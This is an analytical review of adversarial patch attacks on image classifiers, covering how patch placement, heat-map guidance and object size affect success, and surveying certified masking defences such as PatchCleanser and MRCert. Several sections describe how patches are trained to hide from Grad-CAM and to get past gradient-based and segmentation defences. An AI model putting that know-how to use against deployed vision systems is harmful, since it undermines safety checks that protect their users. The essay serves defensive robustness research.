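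How much placement matters also depends on the strength of the patch. In the four-cell example, a patch that gives "soccer ball" a value of 24 makes the classifier answer "soccer ball" wherever it is placed, but a medium-strength patch, which gives a value of 10, does so only on the head. Placement will therefore look more important in experiments with medium-strength patches than in experiments with strong ones.

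### Moving one patch around the picture

Kimhi and colleagues built a benchmark, PatchMap, to measure how a patch's success varies with its position. They took ten ready-made patches, each optimised to make networks give one label, such as "plate" or "electric guitar". They pasted these onto ImageNet photographs at positions two pixels apart and at widths of 50, 25 and 10 pixels, and recorded ResNet-50's label and confidence each time. They didn't adapt the patches to each position, so any difference in success between positions comes from placement alone.

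They also tested a quick rule for choosing a position. A separate network, trained to outline objects, gives each pixel a probability of belonging to an object. The rule puts the patch where these probabilities have the highest sum. The table shows how often two of the patches changed ResNet-50's label. The last column counts a picture if the patch worked in at least one position.

| Patch | Random position | On the object | Best position for each picture |
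|---|---|---|---|
| Plate, 50 pixels | 39% | 46% | 84% |
| Plate, 25 pixels | 19% | 21% | 79% |
| Guitar, 50 pixels | 32% | 36% | 94% |
| Guitar, 25 pixels | 19% | 22% | 82% |

For the larger Plate patch, the rule gains 7 of the 45 points between a random position and the best one. For the smaller version, it gains 2 of 60. Much of the object therefore can't be a weak point. Kimhi and colleagues' example maps also show this, since the most damaging positions were mostly on the object but much of the object wasn't among them. That would make sense if the head were a weak point and the flank weren't.

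The 7-point difference probably understates the difference between object and background, because many random positions are also on the object. If half of them are, and patches there succeed 46% of the time, patches on the background must succeed 32% of the time to give an average of 39%. The difference would then be 14 points, but a patch on the background would still work about 70% as often as one on the object.

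The rule is also a poor way to find the decisive region. The outlining network was trained on PASCAL VOC, which has only 20 classes, so it may miss many of the objects in ImageNet's 1,000 classes. On a large cow, dozens of positions give almost the same total, so nothing in the rule favors the head. PatchMap therefore tests whether an object is a good place for a patch, but doesn't test the decisive region within it.

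### Checking the claims against the tables

Kimhi and colleagues claim that their rule beats random placement by 8 percentage points on average, but in their results the gain averages 4 points across all 25 combinations of patch, size and network. It ranges from 2 to 7 points. For the 50-pixel Plate patch, it is 6 or 7 points on the four ordinary networks and 3 on an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Since the rule did better than random placement in every combination, its advantage is probably real.

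Kimhi and colleagues also claim a gain of 13 points over fixed positions, which matches their figures for the same patch. But the fixed positions were a weak comparison. They tried four preset offsets from the centre of the picture and kept the best, which still did worse than a random position in nearly every test. This is surprising, because the main object in a photograph is usually near the middle. The paper doesn't give the size of the offsets, so we can't tell whether these patches covered the object.

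The 10-pixel patch covers 100 of the image's 50,176 pixels, which is 0.2%, not "barely 2%" as the paper states. The correct figure makes the patch's effect more surprising. On ResNet-18, a smaller network, the patch changed the label in 27% of pictures when it was on the object and 18% when it was at a random position.

The number of tests is unclear as well. With 50,000 photographs, ten patches, three sizes and 12,544 positions, a full sweep would need about 19 billion pictures, or about 15 billion without the positions where the patch would stick out of the frame. The paper reports 110 million passes through the network in one place and over 150 million in another, which is about 1% of that. Batches of 100 or more pictures per pass would explain the difference, but the paper also puts the number of predictions at about 100 million. If PatchMap covers only a sample, the best-position figures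 depend on which pictures and positions are in it.

### The best of many positions

The 84% is high partly because it comes from picking the best of many attempts. If a patch had a 39% chance of success at each of four positions, independently, at least one would work on $1 - 0.61^4 = 86\%$ of pictures. Real positions aren't independent, since the patch fails everywhere on some pictures and neighbouring positions tend to give the same result. Still, weak points scattered at random, with no relation to what the network relies on, could also produce a very high figure. This matters for explaining the weakness, though not for an attacker who can test every position.

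The 50-pixel Guitar patch does better than the 50-pixel Plate patch at the best position (94% against 84%) but worse at a random one (32% against 39%). Two patches of the same size hide the same pixels at any given position, so both differences must come from the pixels the patches add rather than the evidence they hide.

Patch size points the same way. The 10-pixel Plate patch has a twenty-fifth of the area of the 50-pixel one, but it still changed the label of 69% of pictures at the best position. If it did this by hiding evidence, most pictures would have to depend on a spot 10 pixels wide. (Some of the 69% will again be due to picking the best of many positions.)

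The benchmark did not test a plain grey square at the same positions. Such a square would hide as much as the Plate patch but add hardly any evidence for a particular class. If the square also gained 7 points from being on the object, hidden evidence would explain the gain. If it rarely changed the label at any position, nearly all of the Plate patch's success would come from its own pixels.

The existing data could give a partial answer, because PatchMap records the predicted label at every patch position. If ResNet-50 predicts "plate" when the Plate patch is added, the patch has probably injected evidence for that class, but if the prediction changes from one dog breed to another, the patch has more likely hidden evidence. Comparing how often each happens on and off the object would show roughly how the two effects depend on position.

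### Attacks guided by heat maps

A heat map for the true label is a more direct guide to the decisive region than an object's outline. In *Visually Imperceptible Adversarial Patch Attacks on Digital Images*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2020) used Grad-CAM to produce such a map. They changed only the pixels where the map exceeded a threshold, by small amounts that increased with the map's value. The attack succeeded on 99.9% of CIFAR-10 pictures and 99.8% of ImageNet pictures.

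This doesn't show that the heat map helped, because they didn't attack a region of the same size somewhere else. CW, a whole-image attack, also succeeded on 97.4% of the CIFAR-10 pictures, so there was little room for improvement. The heat-map attack is also much more like a whole-image perturbation than a usual patch attack. On CIFAR-10, it changed 2,333 of the 3,072 colour values in a picture, none by more than 7% of the range.

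Qian and colleagues ran something close to the grey-square test. When they blacked out the highlighted region in 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, the accuracy of several VGGs and ResNets fell by at least 60%. When they blacked out everything else, it fell by at most 3%. They describe the highlighted region as smaller than the rest of the picture, but if it is as large as the area their attack changed, it fills about three quarters of the picture. Blacking out that much would make a network lose most of its accuracy whether or not it relied on any particular part of the object.

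In *Inconspicuous Adversarial Patches for Fooling Image Recognition Systems on Mobile Devices*, Bai, Luo and Zhao (2021) used real patches that covered less than 2% of the picture. They placed each patch where Grad-CAM was highest and trained it to blend in with its surroundings. On 100 photographs, Inception v3 gave the wrong label 99.6% of the time. They don't report results for random positions either. They also counted every wrong label as a success, even if the network would have made the same mistake without a patch. This may be why patches made for Inception v3 with each of the four methods they compared appeared to fool GoogLeNet at least 97% of the time.

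Bai and colleagues also stuck printed patches on five street signs, and the network's accuracy over 75 photographs fell from 89.3% to 45.3%. They don't report a test with plain stickers, which would have shown how much of the drop came from covering part of the sign.

Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues (2025) compared patch placements in *Seeing Isn't Believing* and found very large differences between them. They trained a network to generate patches and placed these at the peak of a Grad-CAM map, at the centre or at random. The table shows how often the attack succeeded in some of their tests. ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32 are vision transformers with tokens 16 and 32 pixels wide.

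| Network | Patch width | Random | Centre | Peak of heat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 32 pixels | 5.0% | 4.8% | 97.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 64 pixels | 8.7% | 50.5% | 100.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | 32 pixels | 2.7% | 96.7% | 98.4% |
| ViT-B/16 | 64 pixels | 87.9% | 79.9% | 100.0% |
| ViT-B/32 | 32 pixels | 22.3% | 98.0% | 33.4% |

These results support the importance of the decisive region less than they seem to, because the heat map was for the attacker's label, not the true one. If the attacker wants a cow to be classified as a soccer ball, the heat map peaks where the picture already looks most like a soccer ball, which could be the cow's head or a white stone in the grass. So the experiment doesn't test whether covering the evidence for "cow" helps.

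The comparison may also be unfair to the other positions. Kazoom and colleagues describe a training procedure that always places the patch at the heat map's peak. If they tested the same patches at the centre and at random positions, the patches were in places they weren't trained for. Some of the results are also strange. On ViT-B/32, the smaller patch did far better at the centre than at the peak, and the random-position results for this network are identical to those for another transformer, to two decimal places.

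A better patch can also work outside the region the classifier relies on. Subramanya and colleagues put patches of the same 64-pixel width in the top right corner and optimised each one for its picture. ResNet-34 then gave the attacker's label, a randomly chosen class, every time. The 8.7% success rate for random positions on ResNet-50 is therefore due more to how Kazoom and colleagues made their patches than to where they put them.

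### Searching for the position and the pixels together

An attacker can optimise a patch's position as well as its pixels. Kimhi and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Rao, Stutz and Schiele, *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches*, as an example. Its title also names a defence, which is to train the network on patches whose positions have been optimised.

Such a search gives a better idea of how vulnerable a network is, but it doesn't show why a position is good. A patch might do well on a cow's head because it hides the face, or because the head is near the middle of the picture, where the patch can strongly affect cells on all sides. A patch in a corner has neighbouring cells on only two sides, so it is at a disadvantage compared with one in the middle, even if neither hides anything.

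Position clearly matters for very small patches on a ResNet. Lovisotto and colleagues found that their patch did more damage in the centre than in the corner, though the corner patch still did nearly two thirds as much damage as the central one.

### Patches that leave the object alone

The best evidence that a patch needn't cover the decisive region comes from Karmon and colleagues. Some of their patches covered 2% of the picture and could take pixel values outside the range that an image file allows. They slid these patches across 100 photographs that they hadn't used to make the patches. On average, Inception v3 stopped giving the original label at 97% of positions, and it gave the attacker's label with at least 90% confidence at 83% of them.

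So when pixel values have no limit, a patch works in almost any position, as the injected-evidence account predicts. Karmon and colleagues report this sweep of positions only for patches with out-of-range pixel values. With valid pixel values, their corner patches failed to change the label in about a fifth of attempts, so a better position might help.

The results for valid patches also varied greatly with the label the attacker wanted. On photographs of bananas, the classifier's average confidence in that label was 99% with a patch made for "muzzle" and 98% with one made for "baseball", but only 6% with one made for "volcano". The patches were all the same size and in the same corner, so they hid the same pixels. Karmon and colleagues suspect that a volcano is harder to imitate in a small square because its overall shape matters more than its local detail.

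The true label also matters. On photographs of academic gowns, the baseball patch averaged only 18%, and nearly all the other patches scored 0%. Since a patch in the corner should hide little of the gown, these pictures probably contain unusually strong evidence for their label, or evidence that the patch doesn't easily outweigh.

Karmon and colleagues say that none of the changed pixels are on the main object, but this is partly an assumption. They chose corners because those are least likely to contain the object, and they don't report checking each photograph. A large animal could easily extend into a corner, although its most distinctive part usually won't be there.

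They also found that when a patch made for one picture and one position was moved by a single pixel, the network gave the original label again with high confidence. Maps like those in PatchMap use the same ready-made patch everywhere, so a position may look safe only because the patch wasn't made for it.

### Whether patches win by being salient

Brown and colleagues said their sticker worked because it was "much more salient" to networks than real objects. If they are right, a patch doesn't have to cover the region a classifier would otherwise rely on, because the classifier will rely on the patch instead.

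Karmon and colleagues disputed this, because the pixel changes that would most easily undo the error were rarely concentrated on the patch. For patches with valid pixel values, the 42-pixel window with the largest changes overlapped the patch in about 5% of cases when they ranked windows by total change, and in less than 1% when they ranked them by the largest single change. A window placed at random would overlap a patch in the corner about 2.7% of the time, so the overlap was about twice the chance rate by the first measure and below it by the second.

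This is weak evidence against Brown and colleagues, because it measures how easily a pixel can change the score, not how much the pixel contributes to it. Suppose a score is $3a + 3b$, with $a = 100$ and $b = 1$. Almost all of the score comes from $a$, but raising either number by 1 adds 3 points. Similarly, a patch can supply most of the evidence for "soccer ball" even if the easiest way to restore "cow" is to sharpen the cow.

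Grad-CAM takes the size of the features into account and gives very different results. In the experiments of Subramanya and colleagues, ordinary patches accounted for between 62% and 76% of the map for the attacker's label, depending on the network. Ordinary patches are therefore salient in that they seem to supply most of the evidence for the wrong label, but this doesn't show that a patch has to be salient to work.

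### Patches that heat maps miss

Subramanya and colleagues trained patches to fool the classifier without standing out on the Grad-CAM map, and the patches did both. The table compares these penalised patches with ordinary ones. Any change of label counts as a success in the first row, but only a change to the attacker's chosen label counts in the others.

| Network | Success, ordinary | Share of map on patch | Success, with penalty | Share of map on patch |
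|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19, any wrong label | 99.9% | 51% | 99.9% | 3% |
| ResNet-34, chosen label | 100.0% | 62% | 90.3% | 8% |
| DenseNet-121, chosen label | 99.9% | 71% | 93.6% | 5% |

Hiding the patch from the map does not lower the attack's success rate when any wrong label will do. When the attacker wants a particular label, hiding the patch lowers the success rate by 6 to 10 percentage points on these two networks and by 22 on VGG-19.

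The penalty worked even on a network trained on outlined objects to produce more accurate heat maps. The network chose the attacker's label in about 94% of pictures with either kind of patch, but the penalty reduced the patch's share of the heat map from 38% to 3%.

The penalised patches may still be salient by another measure. On maps made by sliding a small black square across the picture, they held 32% of the total saliency, compared with 80% for ordinary patches, but this is still far more than the patch's share of the picture. They are well hidden from Grad-CAM but only partly hidden from a test that removes pixels, which fits with the patch still being the main source of evidence for the wrong label.

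In *IAP*, Dutta and Zhang (2025) make a similar claim for patches that people can hardly see. They choose a position where Grad-CAM for the true label is high and the texture is busy enough to disguise changes. Their patches cover 14% of the picture and produced the attacker's label in 99.5% of cases on ResNet-50. Two older attacks designed without heat maps, including Karmon and colleagues', reached 99.1% and 100% at the same size, so the *IAP* result is no evidence that the heat map made the attack stronger.

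After the attack, the peak of the Grad-CAM map was on the patch in about 30% of pictures on average, and in 46% on ResNet-50. A random point would land on a patch of this size 14% of the time, so the peak was there about twice as often as chance would predict, and more than three times as often on ResNet-50. The 70% of pictures where the peak was outside the patch are therefore weaker evidence than Dutta and Zhang suggest that their patches don't attract attention. Some of the overlap may be due to where they placed the patch, since the map for the true label was already high there.

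Dutta and Zhang's tests against defences are more convincing. Against Hayes's defence, which relies on a gradient map, patches made with Brown and colleagues' method succeeded in 1.4% of cases, those made with Karmon and colleagues' method in 54.0%, and Dutta and Zhang's own in 89.8%. Against another defence, designed to outline and remove the patch, the respective rates were 2.7%, 3.8% and 100%. A patch can therefore fool a classifier without showing the visible signs that these defences rely on, but a patch that blends in seems to need a larger area. On a Swin Transformer, Dutta and Zhang's success rate fell from 99.4% to 72.2% when they reduced the patch from 14% of the picture to 2%.

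## Whether a large object gives spare evidence that protects the label

If a classifier can recognise a cow from its head, its flank or its legs, covering the head shouldn't change the label. Large objects should then be safer than small ones, because the same patch hides a smaller share of them. This protection works only if the network can use the parts that remain visible and the evidence from those parts outweighs whatever the patch adds.

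### Many parts together or a few at a time

Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022), in *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, studied how 13 networks use the parts of an object. They divided each of 5,000 ImageNet pictures into 49 cells and searched for sufficient regions while blurring the other cells. They then removed cells from each region one at a time and counted the smaller regions that still gave the label at least half its original probability.

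A network is called compositional if it combines many parts and can lose any one of them without losing much confidence. It is called disjunctive if any of several small sets of parts is enough. Suppose a compositional network has one sufficient region of six cells on a cow, and any three of those cells, but no two, keep at least half the original probability. The region then contains 41 smaller regions that keep at least half. A disjunctive network might need only the muzzle and an ear, or only the udder and a leg. If just one of these pairs is visible, removing either cell takes away most of the network's confidence. This network has two sufficient regions, but neither contains a smaller region that keeps half the probability.

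| Network | Sufficient regions per picture | Cells per region | Smaller regions that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 6.9 | 7.2 | 330 |
| ResNet-50 | 6.8 | 7.3 | 297 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 10.3 | 6.1 | 5,360 |
| Swin-T | 8.9 | 8.0 | 7,268 |
| DeiT-S | 9.0 | 7.7 | 2,408 |
| DeiT-S, distilled | 10.2 | 5.8 | 468 |

Ordinary transformers are compositional, as is ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network that borrows design ideas from them, while VGG and ResNet-50 are more disjunctive. The distilled DeiT, which learned partly by imitating a convolutional network, is also more disjunctive.

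The last column exaggerates the differences. A region of six cells has only 62 smaller regions, so ten of them could have about 620, but the ConvNeXt average is 5,360. That average must come largely from a minority of pictures with much larger regions, unless the count includes the same smaller region more than once. Sufficient regions can also share cells, so ten regions may not be ten separate parts of an animal.

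Self-attention is not the main cause of compositional behaviour. Jiang and colleagues retrained ConvNeXt and Swin with batch normalisation instead of their usual layer normalisation. Normalisation rescales features between layers. Layer normalisation rescales different features together, while batch normalisation, the usual choice in older convolutional networks, rescales each feature separately. The switch cut the number of smaller regions by 78% in both networks, whereas narrowing their receptive fields had cut it by only about 40%. The researchers suggest that batch normalisation lets a few very strong features dominate, and the strongest features in ConvNeXt did stand out more with it.

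Neither compositional nor disjunctive behaviour gave much protection against Croce and Hein's strong patch attack, which fooled both the compositional DeiT-S and the more disjunctive ResNet-50 on almost every picture. In principle, both behaviours should help when a patch hides part of a cow, because a compositional network loses only a little confidence and a disjunctive one can switch to another set of parts. Jiang and colleagues don't settle which is better. They suspect that relying on a few local features makes a network easier to attack, but they didn't test this with patches.

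### How much of a picture a transformer can lose

Vision transformers tolerate missing parts of an image unusually well. Jiang and colleagues cite *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (2021), in which Naseer and colleagues removed a random half of each ImageNet picture. DeiT-S, a transformer, still labelled 70% of the pictures correctly, while ResNet-50, a convolutional network, got 0.1% right, no better than guessing among 1,000 classes.

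Shitole and colleagues found that ResNet-50 could classify most pictures from a small set of well-chosen cells, so the 0.1% doesn't mean that it needs more than half of an object. Random removal leaves scattered fragments, which look very different from an ordinary photograph. Differences in training may also contribute to the gap between the two kinds of network, which was much smaller when Gu and colleagues trained both the same way and corrupted about half of each picture. Corruption is milder than removal, but the comparison suggests that architecture accounts for only part of the gap that Naseer and colleagues found.

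*PatchCleanser* includes a stricter test, which a classifier passes on a picture only if it gives the right label under every pair of masks. Without special training, a ViT passed on 59.4% of ImageNet pictures and a ResNet on 41.6%, although their ordinary accuracy differed by less than three points. ResMLP, which cuts the picture into squares like a ViT but has no self-attention, passed on 53.1%, so much of the ViT's advantage over the ResNet doesn't require self-attention.

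### Two rounds of masks

Masking turns this tolerance into a guarantee. Suppose an attacker adds a patch to a picture of a dog, and the classifier now labels the picture "cat". The patch's location is unknown, so the defence tries 36 masks, one at a time, which overlap enough that at least one covers the whole patch. Most masks miss the patch, and the label stays "cat". With the mask that covers the whole patch, the label becomes "dog". With another mask that covers only part of the patch, the label happens to become "fox".

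"Cat" is now the majority answer, and "dog" and "fox" are the exceptions. In the second round, the defence checks each exception by leaving its mask in place and adding every mask in turn. The "dog" mask covers the patch, so all 36 answers are "dog" and the defence returns that label. With the "fox" mask in place, one of the second masks covers the patch and changes the answer to "dog". The defence rejects "fox" because the answers differ. If no exception passes this check, the defence returns the majority answer.

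With $F$ for the classifier, $x$ for the clean picture, $y$ for its true label and $\mathcal{M}$ for the set of masks, the condition for a certificate is

$$F(x \odot m_0 \odot m_1) = y \quad \text{for all } m_0, m_1 \in \mathcal{M}.$$

The defence could return a wrong label in three ways, and this condition rules out each of them:

- All the first masks agree on a wrong label. This can't happen, because the mask that covers the patch gives "dog".
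- A wrong exception survives the second round. This can't happen either, because one of the second masks covers the patch and gives "dog".
- The defence falls back on a wrong majority. In that case "dog" is an exception, and its mask has removed the patch, so every second mask also gives "dog". The defence would already have returned it.

With 36 masks there are 666 pairs to check, including each mask paired with itself. The attacker's pixels don't appear in any of them, so the guarantee holds whatever the patch contains.

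The masks have to be larger than the patch. If the picture is $n$ pixels wide, the patch $p$ pixels wide, and there are $k$ mask positions along each side, the distance $s$ between neighbouring masks and the mask width $m$ are

$$s = \left\lceil \frac{n-p+1}{k} \right\rceil, \qquad m = p + s - 1.$$

The masks overlap enough that a patch sticking out of one fits completely inside the next. For a patch 32 pixels wide, which covers 2% of a 224-pixel picture, six mask positions per side give a spacing of $s = 33$ pixels and a mask width of $m = 64$ pixels. Each mask covers 8% of the picture, so a certified picture must keep its label when two masks hide up to 16% of it.

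Using fewer masks makes the defence faster but the test harder, because each mask must be larger. With only four masks, each is 128 pixels wide, and any two different ones hide between 57% and 63% of the picture. A ViT trained with Cutout still passed on 44.3% of ImageNet pictures, with an ordinary accuracy of 82.7%. For a large share of photographs, then, a transformer can lose more than half of the picture in several different ways and still name the object. (The Cutout training had hidden two squares of this same size, so the network was used to such pictures.)

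### Object size and class

Larger objects should be easier to certify because masks of a given size hide a smaller share of them. The table shows the largest share of a square object that two 64-pixel masks can hide.

| Width of object | Share of picture | Most that two masks can hide |
|---|---|---|
| 64 pixels | 8% | 100% |
| 100 pixels | 20% | 72% |
| 200 pixels | 80% | 20% |

As expected, *PatchCleanser* reports that certified accuracy was generally higher for larger objects, with size measured by the area inside ImageNet's object boxes. The paper's explanation is that a patch can completely cover a small object. Objects too large for the patch to cover can also be hard to certify, because a single mask can hide an object twice as wide as the patch.

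This is the most direct evidence that a large object supplies spare evidence, but large objects may also be easier to classify without any masks, which would raise certified accuracy by itself. A certificate also doesn't prove that the spare evidence is on the object, because a picture can be certified even if a mask hides the whole object, as long as the classifier can infer the label from the background.

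Class matters as well as size. The defence certified every validation picture in some classes, including African hunting dogs, hamsters and fields of rapeseed, but only two of the 50 (4%) in each of the classes "Appenzeller" and "screen". ImageNet has three other breeds of Swiss mountain dog besides the Appenzeller, and separate classes for monitors and televisions. A large Appenzeller offers plenty of evidence for "dog", but probably little that distinguishes it from the other three breeds.

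Large digits can also lack spare evidence. In a collection of house numbers, each picture is centred on one digit, which usually fills much of the frame. A ViT without mask training labelled 96.3% of these pictures correctly without an attack, but got certificates for only 18.4% against a 2.4% patch. On photographs of 102 kinds of flower, the same type of network got certificates for 96.3% against a 2% patch. Hiding one stroke can turn an 8 into a 3, whereas a flower has several similar petals. The more separate parts distinguish an object from other classes, the better its label is protected, and size helps only if it adds such parts.

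### How many pictures defences can certify

*PatchCleanser* used a ViT trained with Cutout and certified 62.1% of ImageNet pictures against a patch covering 2% of the image. Its accuracy without an attack was 83.9%, compared with 84.8% for the undefended ViT. PatchGuard's robust masking had certified only 26.0%, largely because it depends on networks with small receptive fields, which are less accurate.

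Certified accuracy falls as the patch grows, from 46.1% for a patch covering 8% of the picture to 20.5% for one covering a quarter of it. Splitting the patch also helps the attacker. On 500 pictures, the defence certified 63.2% against one 2% patch but 45.8% against two 1% patches, because two patches require it to check combinations of four masks.

A defence that only raises an alarm needs less spare evidence. Minority Reports, an earlier method, tries one mask at a time and warns the user if the labels disagree. At its most cautious setting, it certified for 74.3% of ImageNet pictures that no patch covering 2% of the picture could cause an error without setting off the alarm. But an attacker can make it raise the alarm every time, so it helps little where nobody can take over from the classifier.

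Researchers calculate certified accuracy from clean, labelled pictures, but a camera in use may deliver a picture that already has a patch in it. In *MRCert*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) proved that the two-mask check can never certify a patched picture that fools the classifier, because the mask that covers the patch always changes the label. Their defence tries up to four masks at once and can certify some patched pictures. They compared it with PatchCURE, a faster relative of *PatchCleanser*, and with VOT, which classifies many partial views and counts votes. The table gives their results for clean ImageNet pictures.

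| Defence | Accuracy, no attack | Certified, 0.5% patch | Certified, 2% patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOT | 71.4% | 50.9% | 41.2% |
| PatchCURE | 81.4–81.6% | 63.5% | 53.4% |
| MRCert | 81.3% | 57.8% | 39.5% |

PatchCURE's 53.4% and the 62.1% from 2021 come from different transformers, so the lower figure doesn't show that masking has become less effective. On ImageNette, which has ten easy classes, PatchCURE certified 93.7% of pictures against a 2% patch and MRCert certified 89.6%, both with an ordinary accuracy of about 99%.

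The MRCert results also suggest that many pictures have enough spare evidence to keep their label after losing two or three areas, but far fewer can lose four. To certify a clean picture, the defence normally requires the same label under every combination of three masks. To guarantee that it could also certify every patched version of that picture, it requires the right label under every combination of four. With the fourth mask, the share of ImageNet pictures that passed fell from 57.8% to 38.7% for a 0.5% patch, and from 39.5% to 15.6% for a 2% patch.

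Proofs that use neither masks nor votes are still limited to very small networks. *Robustness Verification against Adversarial Patch Attacks via Group-Lasso Semidefinite Relaxation* (Nakagawa, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2026) verified 91 of 100 handwritten digits for a network with two hidden layers of 20 neurons. The attacker could change only one group of four pixels, by a limited amount, and the proof ruled out only one chosen wrong label.

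### Networks that ignore what doesn't fit

A network can also be designed to discount a patch without masks. Cosgrove, Kortylewski and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Out of the Box*, tested compositional networks, or CompNets, which store a model of each class as an arrangement of parts. (The name is similar to the term that Jiang and colleagues use, but here it refers to a specific design.) A CompNet takes its features from a VGG-16 and compares two explanations for each cell $i$ of the grid. Either the cell's features $f_i$ show the part that class $y$ should have at that position, or something else is in the way. Leaving aside that each class has several models, for example for different viewpoints, the score is

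$$\log p(F \mid y) = \sum_i \max\big\{\log p(f_i \mid \text{part of } y \text{ at } i),\ \log p(f_i \mid \text{occluder})\big\}.$$

The occluder model is the same for every class, so a cell that looks like an occluder adds the same amount to every class's score and doesn't change which is highest. The network also scales the feature vector in each cell to length one, so a patch can't gain influence by producing huge values.

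The table shows how often two attacks changed the label on PASCAL3D+, a collection of photographs of objects such as cars. The patches covered up to 10% of the picture. Texture PatchAttack chooses pieces from a stock of textures, while Sparse-RS changes the pixels at random and keeps the changes that work.

| Measure | CompNet | VGG-16 | VGG-16, trained on patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, no attack | 98.2% | 98.8% | 96.0% |
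| Success of Texture PatchAttack, one patch | 7.8% | 91.6% | 34.2% |
| Success of Texture PatchAttack, four patches | 24.9% | 95.4% | 79.5% |
| Success of Sparse-RS, one patch | 18.0% | 99.6% | 75.4% |

The CompNet did far better than either VGG, even though it was trained without patches. In one example, the attack pasted wheels onto a picture, and the CompNet treated them as occluders. Its resistance depended on how much of the object remained visible. With the total area still limited to 10%, eight patches changed the label in 49.2% of pictures. When patches could cover half of the picture, the label changed in 71.8%.

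Traffic signs were much harder for a CompNet, which labelled only 61.7% of German signs correctly even without an attack, because speed limit signs have the same shape and colours and differ only in their digits. Cosgrove and colleagues then trained the features to identify the class from the single most informative position in the picture. Accuracy rose to 75.9%, but the success rate of Texture PatchAttack, with patches covering up to 1% of the picture, rose from 23.7% to 40.6%. This fits the view that relying on one distinctive part makes a network easier to attack once something limits how much evidence a patch can inject. But the success rate may also have risen because the extra signs that the network now got right were borderline cases, which are easy to attack.

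Both attacks used only the network's outputs. An attacker who knew the occluder model could try to design a patch that passes for a real part in the right place, and would probably succeed more often than these rates suggest. The experiment also can't show how much of a CompNet's advantage comes from using parts from across the object and how much comes from limiting what each cell can add.

### When the patch outvotes the rest of the object

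The certificates provide a test of whether spare evidence protects a classifier that has no defence. The ViT without mask training gave the right label under every pair of masks on 59.4% of ImageNet pictures. Each pair of different masks hides far more than a 2% patch, and for every position of the patch, at least one mask covers it completely. So if a patch changes the label of one of these pictures, it can't be because the patch hides evidence.

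*PatchCleanser* describes an attack on an undefended ViT that used 1,000 ImageNet pictures and tried ten random positions for each patch. The attack made the ViT mislabel every picture. On the same pictures, the defended ViT had a certified accuracy of 63.6%. Most of the pictures therefore contained enough evidence to identify the object without the area under the patch, but the undefended ViT still got them wrong.

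Patches made for other networks do much less harm to a ViT. Kumar and Agarwal (2026), in *The Unseen Adversaries*, tested ten patches that other researchers had optimised against three older convolutional networks. The patches lowered the accuracy of a ViT of the same design from 85.1% to 82.7%, and that of a ResNet-50 from 82.7% to 60.9%. These patches also hide part of the picture, but their pixels probably have little effect on a ViT. The test is therefore close to the missing one with a plain grey square, and it suggests that hiding a small area lowers a transformer's accuracy by only a few points. Nearly all the damage from a patch made for the ViT must come from what its pixels add.

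In the clearest demonstration, Zhou and colleagues attacked 500 ImageNet pictures with patches covering 2% of the area. Their transformer labelled none of the patched pictures correctly without masks, and 62.2% correctly with PatchCURE's two rounds of masks. The pictures it labelled correctly still contained evidence for the right label, which the network could use once a mask hid the patch.

Without a patch, the masked transformer labels about 81% of ImageNet pictures correctly and mislabels the other 19%. The two-mask proof implies that, for each mislabeled picture, some pair of masks makes the network mislabel the clean picture. A network that used more of the object could label some of these pictures correctly, but only because the masks have already removed the patch's own evidence.
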